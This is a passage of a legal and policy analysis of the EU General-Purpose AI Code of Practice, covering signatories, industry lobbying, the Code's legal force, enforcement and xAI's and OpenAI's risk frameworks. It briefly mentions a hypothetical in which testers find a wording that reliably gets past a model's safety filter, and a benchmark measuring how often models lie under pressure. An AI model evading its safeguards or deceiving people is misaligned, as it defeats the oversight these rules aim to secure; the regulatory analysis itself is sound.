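The companies that signed gave few reasons connected with safety. Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it hoped the Code "as applied" would help Europeans get secure AI tools, but that it remained concerned about departures from copyright law, disclosure of trade secrets and "steps that slow approvals". Google did not explain the last phrase, which could refer to the stopping rule, since a company that must repeat its assessment will release its model later.

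xAI was more specific. When it announced that it would support the Code, it said that part of the text promoted AI safety, but it called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It then signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. A company that regarded the stopping rule as the Code's worst excess would have done the opposite.

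Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign the code but first needed to read the documents. He welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry, in remarks that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. Kroet reported that companies that signed could expect more legal certainty, and that those that did not could expect more inspections.

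Companies probably had less reason to oppose the acceptance criteria than the copyright rules because they could set the criteria themselves. Many had already made similar promises in Seoul, so the criteria added less to their commitments than compulsory outside assessment did.

### Objections that companies set their own limit

This is arguably the most serious weakness of the acceptance criteria. Safety organisations' best-documented demand was for outside testing, not for the minimum standard or approval by a public body that might have been expected. In its 2025 entry in the German lobbying register, the Future of Life Institute said it aimed to make the Code require testing by qualified, independent third parties.

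The final Code largely meets the demand for outside testing, but such testing does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Suppose independent evaluators correctly find that a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but the company requires strong safeguards only from 95%. The company can still release the model with weak safeguards. To prevent this, someone other than the company would have to judge whether 95% was a reasonable threshold.

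In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, welcomed Measure II.1.2, which required companies to define an unacceptable tier for each listed risk. CDT thought this effectively made companies draw red lines. It also welcomed the requirement to identify processes for deciding not to release a model when safeguards are insufficient.

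CDT overstated the effect of these tiers, since a tier could be unacceptable only without safeguards. The final text gave CDT a firmer stopping rule but dropped the red lines.

Hugging Face objected more directly to companies' discretion, but only over harmful manipulation. In *EU AI Act* (2025), its comments on the third draft, it pointed out that developers would decide for themselves what "harmful" and "manipulation" meant, even though their commercial interests could conflict with public health. The same conflict affects every criterion a company sets, but Hugging Face welcomed the measure on acceptance criteria because it would make release decisions more transparent.

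Küsters, of the German think tank the Centre for European Policy, made a broader version of the complaint in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, warning that the Code could become a meaningless document that merely legitimised existing practices. The criticism fits the limits on risk, which companies still choose. It applies less well to the stopping rule, because the AI Office can examine what was previously a voluntary promise with no enforcer.

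Few critics asked for a common minimum, perhaps partly because of the timing of the drafts. The comparable scale, which could have led to a common minimum, stayed in the draft until March 2025, and final comments were due by the end of that month. By then, many civil society groups were concentrating on fundamental rights.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

Only the mandatory risks automatically need acceptance criteria, so the list a risk is placed on determines whether a company has to decide how much discrimination, for example, it will accept. Fortune (2025) traced how the first three versions treated these risks, and the final text changed this again.

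| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Manipulation and democracy |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Mandatory | Large-scale disinformation and misinformation mandatory |
| Second draft | Mandatory | Large-scale manipulation that threatens fundamental rights or democratic values mandatory |
| Third draft | "For potential consideration" | Harmful manipulation mandatory; other risks to democratic processes "for potential consideration" |
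| Final text | Companies must consider it and decide whether it is systemic | Harmful manipulation mandatory; companies must consider other risks to society and decide |

Civil society groups initially wanted to expand the mandatory list. In its December 2024 submission, CDT (2024) asked the chairs to drop the words "large-scale" and "illegal" from the description of discrimination. It feared that companies would give little priority to discrimination against small minorities because it may never affect many people. ALLAI (2024), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, asked for a separate entry on broad impacts on fundamental rights.

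The providers wanted the opposite. In their joint paper on the second draft, they argued that discrimination was not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. They thought it depended largely on how other companies built the model into their products, and so was especially hard to measure in the model itself.

The third draft followed the providers' position. It moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights onto a second list, and an official summary described them as risks "that providers may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". The drafters argued that other parts of the Act and other EU laws were better suited to these risks, citing the General Data Protection Regulation on personal data, the Digital Services Act on online platforms and the Digital Markets Act on the largest digital companies.

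On 18 March 2025 CDT replied that these laws leave large gaps. The Digital Services Act's risk assessments, for example, apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a model provider that runs neither would have no such duty. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems do not fill the gap, because a system can use a model with systemic risk without being high-risk.

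CDT also challenged the claim that discrimination has nothing to do with advanced capabilities, citing research which found that larger language models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against it. This undermines a blanket assumption that discrimination is unrelated to capability, though the research covers only one kind of prejudice and doesn't show that all discrimination gets worse as models improve.

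Eight of the people who had negotiated the Act also protested in a letter to the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen, which Fortune published in full. The signatories included Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council. They wrote that making the assessment of these risks voluntary "was never the intention" of their agreement, and argued that a code must not narrow a legal text the co-legislators had agreed on. Similarly, eco argued that a code must not extend the text.

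The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) called the optional treatment "unacceptable" and contrary to Article 56(4) of the Act, but eco praised the narrower list for its focus on high-impact capabilities.

The replies to the letter were cautious. Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs and a former member of the European Parliament, told Fortune that she and her colleagues looked forward to further discussion as they drafted the final version. The Commission said it would respond in due course. Benifei, who had met AI Office staff, expected improvements.

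Both sides could find support in the Act. Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, which favours the third draft. But it also lists fundamental rights among the interests that a systemic risk can harm, and Recital 110 mentions discriminatory content and bias. The critics' strongest point is that a company could treat a risk as optional even if it met every part of the legal definition.

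Part of the problem is the Act's definition of systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, by Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, questions why large-scale discrimination should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. If many companies use the same biased model for hiring, lending and content moderation, its errors spread across all three, even if the model is far from the frontier. A code could not remove this restriction without departing from the Act.

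The final Code is a compromise. It keeps the four mandatory risks, but its Appendix 1 no longer lists risks for optional consideration. Risks to fundamental rights now fall under each company's own search for further systemic risks. The third draft already called for companies to consider reasonably foreseeable risks beyond the mandatory four, so the practical difference may be modest.

Bitkom, Germany's main digital industry association, wrote in *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025) that the final Code was simpler and closer to the law than early drafts, but objected to its open-ended duty to look for further risks. Leading members of the European Parliament accepted the final text as a compromise that kept core protections.

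The result is still weak for acceptance criteria, because every additional systemic risk means more assessment, which gives a company an incentive to conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model.

### The objection to the risks that remained

Hugging Face wanted a shorter mandatory list for different reasons. It accepted cyber offence, which it considered concrete and measurable, but asked the chairs to move the other three risks to the optional list until the Code's first review, expected two years later. It argued that current models posed no immediate biological risk, that there was no convincing evidence that better models made misinformation on platforms much worse, and that loss of control was "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard.

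Hugging Face worried mainly that, without agreed scientific methods, a large company could comply by producing tests that looked relevant, while small and open developers that depend on shared research could not show that they had been careful. The chairs expected the rules to affect only 5 to 15 companies, but Hugging Face doubted this because small teams were already building state-of-the-art systems.

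The chairs kept all four risks. The measurement problem was real, and companies still struggle to define tiers for harmful manipulation. But removing a risk from the list because it is hard to measure would have let companies ignore it when they understood it least. Cost is a better argument for giving small developers easier procedures or shared tests than for removing a risk.

The point about loss of control has also become less convincing, because experts cited the 2026 attack on Hugging Face itself as an example of it.

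### Access to the drafters

Companies had more opportunities than civil society to make their case. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary in September 2024, and participants could comment in writing on each draft. Providers were also invited to separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, found that 15 of the invitees on the reported list, nearly half, were US companies.

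According to the investigation, other participants submitted questions through an online platform before the meetings, and the organisers usually took the ten with the most votes. Participants could not unmute themselves or comment in writing during a meeting. Sources told the investigators that nobody circulated the minutes of the provider workshops, despite a commitment to do so. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

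There were reasons to treat providers differently. Article 56(3) of the Act allows the AI Office to invite providers to take part in drawing up codes, while civil society, academics and other experts may "support the process". Only providers are bound by the duties, and they know their models best. The chairs could also meet any other participant who asked. These are good reasons to consult companies closely about what is technically possible, but weaker reasons to give them more say over which risks matter or how much risk is acceptable, because those questions concern the public at least as much.

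Google, by contrast, complained at a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but a workshop with the chairs gives a developer more influence than being one participant among hundreds. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. The claim of equal access is hard to accept given the provider workshops.

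The consultants that the AI Office hired to support the process also drew criticism. The investigation found that all three, Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, had ties to large model providers. Insiders said that the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be problematic. In June 2025 the two campaign groups were planning a complaint to the European Ombudsman (Euronews, 2025). The evidence shows a risk of bias in how comments reached the chairs, but no example of the consultants distorting a comment.

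*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reported that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text near the end of the drafting. Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission. On 25 June, a group that included the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton warned the Commission against giving in to industry pressure. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* reported that the Commission nevertheless planned workshops on 2 and 3 July to persuade companies to sign.

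### How much influence the evidence shows

Discrimination is the best-documented case. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained documents in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for the Code to make discrimination an optional risk. The third draft made it optional. The identical wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated their lobbying, but it does not show that the lobbying led the chairs to change the text.

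Another possible explanation is that the chairs already had doubts about the entry and the companies' answers only confirmed them. In their joint paper, the providers pointed out that the chairs had themselves raised the question in the feedback form for the second draft. The chairs also had a legal argument in Article 3(65).

It is also unclear whether industry criticism led the chairs to remove the key performance indicators. A two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which Google Germany sent to the finance ministry in February 2025, warned that the indicators would "set perverse incentives". Another industry paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, criticised the target for engineering hours. A month later the chairs removed the indicators, partly because companies could game them, citing the target for engineering hours as an example. Their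 reasons closely match the criticism, but the criticism was right, and independent experts could have reached the same view on their own.

Industry also lost some important arguments. The chairs kept outside evaluators, pre-release assessment and all four mandatory risks, which would have been obvious things to remove if companies had controlled the text.

The loosening of the acceptance criteria is harder to trace. The duty to mark a tier as unacceptable and the link to AI Office guidance both disappeared between March and July 2025. The chairs published no drafts in that period, though some companies could see the text, according to Nemitz and Oueslati. The joint paper contains the general complaint about future guidance but no objection to the unacceptable tier. Companies may have objected to the tier in private, or the chairs may have dropped it for their own reasons.

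The chairs could also have made concessions that nobody asked for, because they knew the Code needed signatures. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Lobbying papers would not show such concessions, and the drafts are an imperfect record of them. In the preface to the second draft, the chairs warned that they might later drop feedback they had included, and that an unchanged passage might be one they had not yet considered.

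Much of the public evidence comes from leaks and from a register that covers lobbying in Germany, so it probably shows more of what companies told governments than of what they told the chairs. The chairs could fill that gap, but under their confidentiality declaration they cannot explain until 10 July 2030 why they dropped the unacceptable tier, unless the AI Office approves it earlier.

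## The Code's legal force

The Code has legal effect only because of Article 55(2) of the Act, which lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard have to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it complies with the AI Act, but not its obligations under the Act. A signatory can offer its Framework and Model Reports, including its acceptance criteria, as proof, while a non-signatory such as Meta has to persuade the Commission that another method is adequate.

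### Why the Code gives no presumption of conformity

Under Article 55(2), only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. A company that met a standard covering systemic risk would be presumed compliant unless the Commission could prove otherwise. With the Code, the Commission weighs the evidence in each case, so a signatory that followed every measure could in theory still be in breach of Article 55.

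Gardhouse and colleagues are not the only ones to confuse the two. But Recital 41 of the EU's July 2026 amending regulation describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that they do not grant a presumption of conformity.

A signatory that keeps to the Code is fairly safe. The Commission has publicly endorsed the text, and EU law protects legitimate expectations, so a public body cannot easily penalise someone for relying on its clear assurances. This protection is weaker for acceptance criteria than for most of the Code, because the Commission could still argue that a very lax risk tier was not "appropriate", as the Code requires.

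No harmonised standard covers the duties in Article 55, and the Commission had not requested one in the months after they took effect. The amendment requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", but only for the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems. The Code will therefore probably remain the main reference for systemic risk for some time.

### Which codes count as "approved"

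The sentence in Article 55(2) about alternative means of compliance refers to an "approved" code, but the Act does not define "approved". The original Article 56(6) described two procedures that could count as approval. In the first, the AI Office and the AI Board assessed whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and published the result. In the second, the Commission could "approve" a code and give it "general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, a binding measure on which a committee of member states votes.

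The choice of verb favours the reading that companies can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance only if the Commission has approved it by implementing act. The Commission seemed to agree at first, since its published answers on the Code linked this use to such approval. But it is not known to have adopted an implementing act. If that reading were correct, the companies that signed in 2025 would have had to show alternative means of compliance, just like those that refused.

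In its guidelines on general-purpose models of 18 July 2025, the Commission stated that a positive assessment by the AI Office and the Board was enough. This is the better reading. The drafters of Article 56 seem to have borrowed from EU data protection law, under which a supervisory authority approves a code of conduct and the Commission may then separately give it general validity. A simple procedure is also sensible for a code with a modest legal effect.

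What general validity would have added is unclear, because the Act does not attach any specific consequence to it. There are at least two possibilities:

- **The Code as the only route.** Every provider would have had to demonstrate compliance by reference to the Code, whether or not it had signed. Meta would then have needed capability tiers and a stopping rule.
- **Recognition across the EU.** The act would only have confirmed that the Code counted in every member state. This would have changed little, since the Commission supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU anyway.

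The stronger version is hard to reconcile with Article 55(2), which expressly lets providers use other means of demonstrating compliance. Still, a company that refused to sign could not have ruled it out.

Only an implementing act could have given the Code general validity. Its endorsement in August 2025 was an assessment of adequacy. Some commentary assumed that the Code already had general validity, and the law firm Latham & Watkins wrote that the endorsement had given it that status.

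### The assessments of August 2025

The assessments came out on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. The Commission issued its assessment as an opinion. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the opinion confirmed that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, though the Code remains non-binding.

According to Digital Policy Alert's summary of the opinion, the Safety and Security Chapter requires providers to evaluate their models, for example through adversarial testing and simulations. The evaluations must be reproducible and transparent, and must inform decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. The Commission concluded that the Code contributes to the proper application of the Act. It added that the Board would issue a separate assessment and that the Code remained subject to monitoring and possible changes.

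The Commission thus endorsed a chapter in which decisions on acceptable risk are central and each company sets its own limit. It would therefore find it hard to argue later that Article 55 requires a public authority to set the limit, but it can still object to a particular company's limit.

The endorsement might also allow the Court of Justice to interpret the Code. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because the standard formed part of EU law, even though a private organisation had written it. The argument for the Code is similar, since the AI Office organised the drafting and the Commission assessed the result, but it is weaker because the Code gives no presumption of conformity. If the Court accepted the argument, it could rule on what makes a tier "appropriate", which the chairs left open.

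### What the July 2026 amendment changed

Point 21 of the amending regulation replaced Article 56(6). The table compares the old and new wording, both of which appear in *Article 56*.

| | Original text | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55 | AI Office and Board | Commission, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Who publishes the assessment | AI Office and Board | Commission |
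| Who monitors whether the code achieves its objectives | AI Office and Board | Commission and Board |
| Can the Commission give a code general validity? | Yes, by implementing act | No |

Replacing the AI Office with the Commission makes little difference, because Article 3(47) already provides that references to the Office mean the Commission. The change to the Board's role matters more. Under the old text, a Board that considered the Code's acceptance criteria too weak could have withheld its part in the joint assessment, but under the new text it can only give an opinion. The Commission has to take that opinion seriously and would probably have to explain any disagreement, but it can decide alone.

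Recital 41 gives the reason for removing general validity. Lawmakers wanted to keep harmonised rules only where strictly necessary, and they saw no strict need for an implementing act to approve codes with such limited effect.

The Commission had already done without one for another code, on labelling AI-generated content. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the Commission issued a positive opinion on that code on 8 July 2026 and that the Board endorsed the assessment the next day.

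The only workable meaning of "approved" in Article 55(2) is now that the Commission has assessed the code as adequate. The amendment left the word unchanged, but the Act no longer contains a procedure called approval. On a literal reading, no code could qualify, and even signatories would have to show alternative means of compliance. That would be absurd, because the same paragraph lets providers rely on codes.

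Recital 41 supports this by confirming that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate" under Article 56(6). It cites Articles 53(4) and 54(2) as the basis, but 54(2) is almost certainly a slip for 55(2), since Article 54 concerns the representatives that non-EU companies must appoint. The amendment therefore settled the dispute about approval in favour of the Commission's 2025 guidelines, but it did so in the preamble, and changing one word in the article would have been clearer.

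### The remaining power to adopt common rules

Because the amendment removed general validity, the Commission can no longer extend the Code itself to companies that refused it. Under Article 56(9), which the amendment left unchanged, the Commission may still adopt common rules for implementing Articles 53 and 55 if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office "deems it is not adequate" after an assessment under paragraph 6.

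The chairs met the deadline for finalising a code, but the other situation, a finding that the Code is inadequate, could still arise. In the English text, the date seems to apply only to finalising a code, and paragraph 6 requires the Commission to keep evaluating whether codes achieve their objectives. The Commission could therefore change its mind, declare the Code inadequate and adopt common rules in its place. A company could reasonably reply that paragraph 9 deals with the launch of the first code and has served its purpose, but the wording slightly favours the Commission.

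Common rules would bind every provider of a model with systemic risk, and they are the only way for the Commission to impose acceptance criteria on all of them without new legislation. The rules could not go beyond what Article 55 requires. To adopt them, the Commission would have to go back on its endorsement of the Code, and a committee of member states could block the rules. If signatories resist a stricter version of the Code, the Commission is more likely to threaten common rules than to adopt them.

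### Signing one chapter

The Code's stopping rule is in the Safety and Security Chapter, so it matters whether a company can sign the Code without that chapter. Article 56(7) of the Act partly settles this by letting providers whose models pose no systemic risk adhere only to the parts covering the duties in Article 53, in practice the Transparency and Copyright chapters. It does not provide for any other partial adherence.

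xAI made a different choice. On 31 July 2025 it announced that it would sign the Safety and Security Chapter, as reported in Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The European Commission accepted this and lists xAI separately, with a note that it must prove compliance on transparency and copyright by alternative adequate means. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's benefits for the matters that the chapter covers.

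It is unclear whether the Act allows a company to sign only some of the Code's chapters. The signature form commits a company to the Code as a whole, and the Commission always referred to a single code during the drafting. However, three groups of chairs wrote the chapters separately, and the Commission published them as separate documents. A court is unlikely to settle the question, because neither the Commission nor the companies that benefit from partial signing have any reason to challenge it.

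If xAI can leave out two chapters, another company can presumably leave out the third. A developer of a very capable model could sign only the transparency and copyright chapters, appear on the Commission's list, and never promise to hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The list is therefore poor evidence of who has made that promise, unless the Commission continues to note partial signatures.

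The Safety and Security Chapter is also open to providers that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk. They have to specify which of their models will follow it. Article 55 does not apply to these providers, so they could not be fined under it for breaking a commitment in the chapter.

### Breaking the Code and breaking the Act

A fine under Article 101 can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for providers with a turnover below €500 million.

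The Commission can impose a fine if a provider intentionally or negligently did one of the following:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- ignored a formal request for information under Article 91, or answered it with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- refused to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92;
- failed to comply with a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93.

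Breaking a code of practice is not on the list, so if a signatory breaks the Code, the Commission still has to show that the company did one of these four things. Breaches of the Code and the Act often coincide, but either can occur without the other.

| What the company does | Breach of the Code? | Breach of Article 55? |
|---|---|---|
| A signatory sets a very cautious tier and releases a model with slightly weaker safeguards than the tier requires, but little risk remains | Yes | Probably not |
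| A signatory faithfully applies a tier so lax that grave risks pass | Arguably, because the tier is not "appropriate" | Probably |
| A signatory releases a model whose grave risk it has itself found unacceptable | Yes | Almost certainly |
| A non-signatory has no criteria but strong safeguards | No, because it never accepted the Code | Depends on whether Article 55 requires criteria |

The first row shows why the distinction is useful. If every company that breached its own criteria also breached the Act, a cautious company would run a greater risk of fines than a careless one, and lawyers would advise companies to set their tiers as high as they could defend. The distinction reduces that incentive but does not remove it, because the AI Office still has more occasions to question a company with stricter criteria.

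### A signatory that breaks its own criteria

In the earlier cyber example, the fictional company required a working filter for its Tier 2 models, and its testers found a wording that reliably got past it. Suppose the company releases the model anyway, without fixing the filter or restricting access.

It breaks Measure 4.2 on the day of release. The case could then develop as follows:

1. **The AI Office finds out.** The company owes the Office a Model Report by the day of release, with the results of its tests. If the report is honest, it reveals the failure. If the company leaves the failure out, the Office may only learn of it from an outside researcher or an attack.
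2. **The Office contacts the company.** The European Commission has promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they need time after signing to put every measure in place. That promise would not help much here, because the company had its criteria ready and ignored them.
3. **The Commission asks for documents.** Under Article 91 it can demand the test results and the records of the decision to release. A misleading answer is a ground for a fine on its own. A misleading Model Report breaks the Code but is not on the list in Article 101, unless it also amounts to an infringement of Article 55.
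4. **The Commission tests the model.** Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk.
5. **The Commission requests measures.** If the evaluation gives rise to a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, it can request mitigation under Article 93. It can also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before doing so it may open a structured dialogue, and it can make any commitments that the company offers there legally binding.
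6. **The Commission considers a fine.** It must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond.

To impose a fine based on Article 55, the Commission would have to show that the company intentionally or negligently failed to assess or mitigate the risk. The best evidence would be the company's Framework, in which the company wrote that a Tier 2 model needs a working filter for its risk to be acceptable, and explained why. The company would also find it difficult to claim that the failure was an innocent mistake, because its testers had reported it.

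The company could still defend itself by arguing that its criteria were stricter than the law required. For example, it might show that other safeguards, such as identity checks, had reduced the risk so far that the broken filter made little difference. If the evidence supported this, the company would have broken the Code but complied with the Act. It would have to explain, however, why it had not done that analysis before the release, since Measure 4.2 would have allowed it to proceed after properly finding the risk acceptable.

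Signing could affect the size of any fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments made in codes of practice when it sets the amount, and the July 2025 guidelines present this as a possible reason to reduce the fine. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect smaller fines as well as less scrutiny. However, Article 101 does not limit the effect to reductions. A company that broke the commitment at issue would be unlikely to get a reduction for having made it, and the Commission might treat the breach as a sign that the infringement was deliberate.

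Signatories may withdraw from the Code at any time, so a company determined to release the model could withdraw and release it the same day without breaking Measure 4.2, the stopping rule. Withdrawing would not help it much under the Act. Article 55 would still apply, the company would now have to show alternative means of compliance, and the Commission could still demand the records from the period when it was a signatory.

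### A non-signatory with no criteria

A company that has not signed the Code and has no rule for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable must still notify the Commission if it trains a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The notice is due within two weeks of the company reaching that figure or knowing that it will. The company must then report to the AI Office what it does to comply with Article 55.

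The European Commission expects providers that have not signed the Code to explain how their measures ensure compliance. It suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with the Code's, which makes the Code the standard of comparison even for companies that rejected it. A provider with no measures comparable to those in Commitment 4 would have nothing to enter for that commitment. It could decline to use this format, since the Act does not require it, but it would have to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

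A company that doesn't sign may also receive more requests for information and for access to its model throughout the model's lifecycle. The Commission says this is because it knows less about how non-signatories comply. According to Bertuzzi, the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta declined and kept its right to comply by other means, but the prospect of more requests does give companies an incentive to sign.

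If the provider offers no explanation, the Commission may not have to decide whether Article 55 requires acceptance criteria. Under Article 55(2), the provider "shall demonstrate" adequate means of compliance, so failing to demonstrate any is probably an infringement in itself.

If the company answers that it takes every practicable precaution and needs no threshold, the Commission would have to rely on the disputed meaning of "assess and mitigate". If the Commission fined the company on that ground, the company would have a reason to challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase fines under the Act. Such a challenge is probably the most likely way for a court to decide whether Article 55 requires acceptance criteria.

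The Commission might prefer to avoid that test, and it can if the model is dangerous. It could evaluate the model under Article 92, find that it gives serious help to attackers, and request specific safeguards under Article 93. If the company refused, the refusal would be a ground for a fine. None of these steps depends on whether the company has acceptance criteria. The lack of criteria matters more when the model's risk is uncertain, because the Commission then most needs to know how the company decided to go ahead.

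### Enforcement since August 2026

In September 2026, a month after the Commission's enforcement powers began, its page on the Code had no mention of proceedings against any provider. This is weak evidence that the Commission was inactive, because it does not have to announce a request for information or a structured dialogue, and the early steps in a case would normally be confidential. Before its powers began, the Commission encouraged "close informal cooperation" while companies were training their models.

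Some recent releases may not yet have to comply with the rules. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as the same model. If a company released a model in June 2025, trained it further and sold the result under a new name in October 2026, the new product could still benefit from the transitional period. The Commission acknowledges this, and also that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a release qualifies, because that can depend on unpublished details of the training process. A researcher who sees a powerful model released without proper safeguards therefore cannot be sure that Article 55 already applies to it.

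The number of signatories has fallen. Twenty-six companies had signed by the start of August 2025. The European Commission listed 28 in April 2026 but only 21 in September, not counting xAI. Eight names were gone from the list, including Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology, and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. The Commission gives no reason for the removals. None of the eight is a leading model developer, so the change has little effect on the stopping rule.

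The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, which suggests a first review by the summer of 2027. Possible reasons for an update include new standards, changes in the technology or the risks, and experience with enforcement. In an emergency, such as an imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm, the Commission would consider issuing rapid guidance on the Act or seeking a rapid update of the Code.

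A review could restore what the final text dropped, such as the duty to mark one tier as unacceptable. But signatories would have to agree, because the Commission will invite them to sign any new version. A company that preferred the 2025 text could decline, and the Commission has not explained whether that company could keep relying on the old version. If it could, each company would in effect choose which version applied to it. If the Commission found the old version no longer adequate, a company that refused the new one would have to demonstrate compliance by other means, as Meta does now.

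## The criteria providers have published

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each published a framework written at least partly for regulators. The frameworks describe fairly well how the companies decide whether to release a model, but contain very little about how much risk the companies accept.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, and xAI (2026) published the latest version of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* on 30 June. The table compares both with Measure 4.1. It also covers the framework xAI (2025) published in August 2025, six weeks after the final Code, because that framework contained numerical criteria that the company has since dropped.

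| | xAI, August 2025 | xAI, June 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the criteria measurable? | Yes, but they measure behaviour, not capability | No criterion published | Partly: tiers described in words, pass marks unpublished |
| Is there a tier not yet reached? | No tiers | Tiers mentioned but not described | Three tiers for three of the four risks; system cards, not the framework, report the levels models have reached |
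| Is there a safety margin? | None attached to the numbers | Mentioned but not described | Mentioned, with one example |
| Why is the remaining risk acceptable? | Explained only for nuclear and radiological risk | Not explained | Not explained |

### xAI's numerical limits

In August 2025 xAI set two "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment":

- **Biology and chemistry.** The model must answer "less than 1 out of 20" restricted queries. The queries come from an internal test set that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
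- **Loss of control.** The model must have a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a public benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

Both limits are easy to apply, but neither is a systemic risk tier in the Code's sense, because tiers must be defined by what a model can do. The answer rate mostly measures how well the safeguards work, and the dishonesty rate measures a propensity. A model able to give instructions for making a dangerous pathogen would still pass the biology test if it refused often enough.

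The limits are also generous. A model that answered 4% of restricted queries would pass. If the responses were independent, a user who asked 20 such questions would have a 56% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.96²⁰). A 5% limit could be defensible, since one answer may be of little use to someone who needs help with many steps, but xAI did not explain why it chose 5% rather than 1%.

The MASK limit is harder to defend, since a model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would meet it. A critic argued in the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the benchmark has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. That is slightly overstated, because a model that deceives people is harder to control, but a test of honesty in conversation cannot show whether a model could evade shutdown.

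xAI came closest to a proper justification on nuclear and radiological weapons. It concluded that its models "generally pose an acceptable risk" because it was reasonably confident that they had not trained on secret nuclear information, and because strict controls on nuclear material would stop anyone from acting on their answers. Someone who disagrees can at least examine those reasons. For cyberattacks, xAI had no number and relied on outside tests that put its models below a human professional.

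The August framework also conflicted with the Code's stopping rule, Measure 4.2, which has no exception for benefits. The Future of Life Institute (2025) quoted xAI's argument that the expected benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". xAI had already announced that it would sign the chapter.

xAI (2025) kept both numbers in its update of 30 December, which it wrote to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. That law, often called SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

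The June 2026 version no longer contains the two numbers or any named benchmark. It follows the Code much more closely, and in it xAI promises to proceed only if it finds a model's systemic risks acceptable. To make that finding, the company writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" and adds "appropriate safety margins", but it does not describe any of the tiers or margins.

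Those phrases are part of two consecutive sentences that also appear word for word in OpenAI's framework. xAI probably took them from OpenAI, which published first, although both companies could have used a common source. In OpenAI's document, the sentences refer to tiers listed on the following pages, but xAI's document has no such list.

Published tiers would have been especially useful for cyber offence. In June 2026 xAI wrote that frontier models could already give attackers "meaningful uplift" in developing exploits and carrying out campaigns. This was a large change from its assessment six months earlier, but without tiers outsiders cannot tell whether the change triggered stronger safeguards. xAI also promises a full risk assessment only once a year, while the Code normally requires an updated report on a signatory's most capable models every six months.

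xAI tightened the rule for applying its criteria and removed the explicit limit, as the Code's chairs did in the last months of drafting. Its 2025 numbers were poor criteria, but critics could identify and explain their flaws.

### OpenAI's capability tiers

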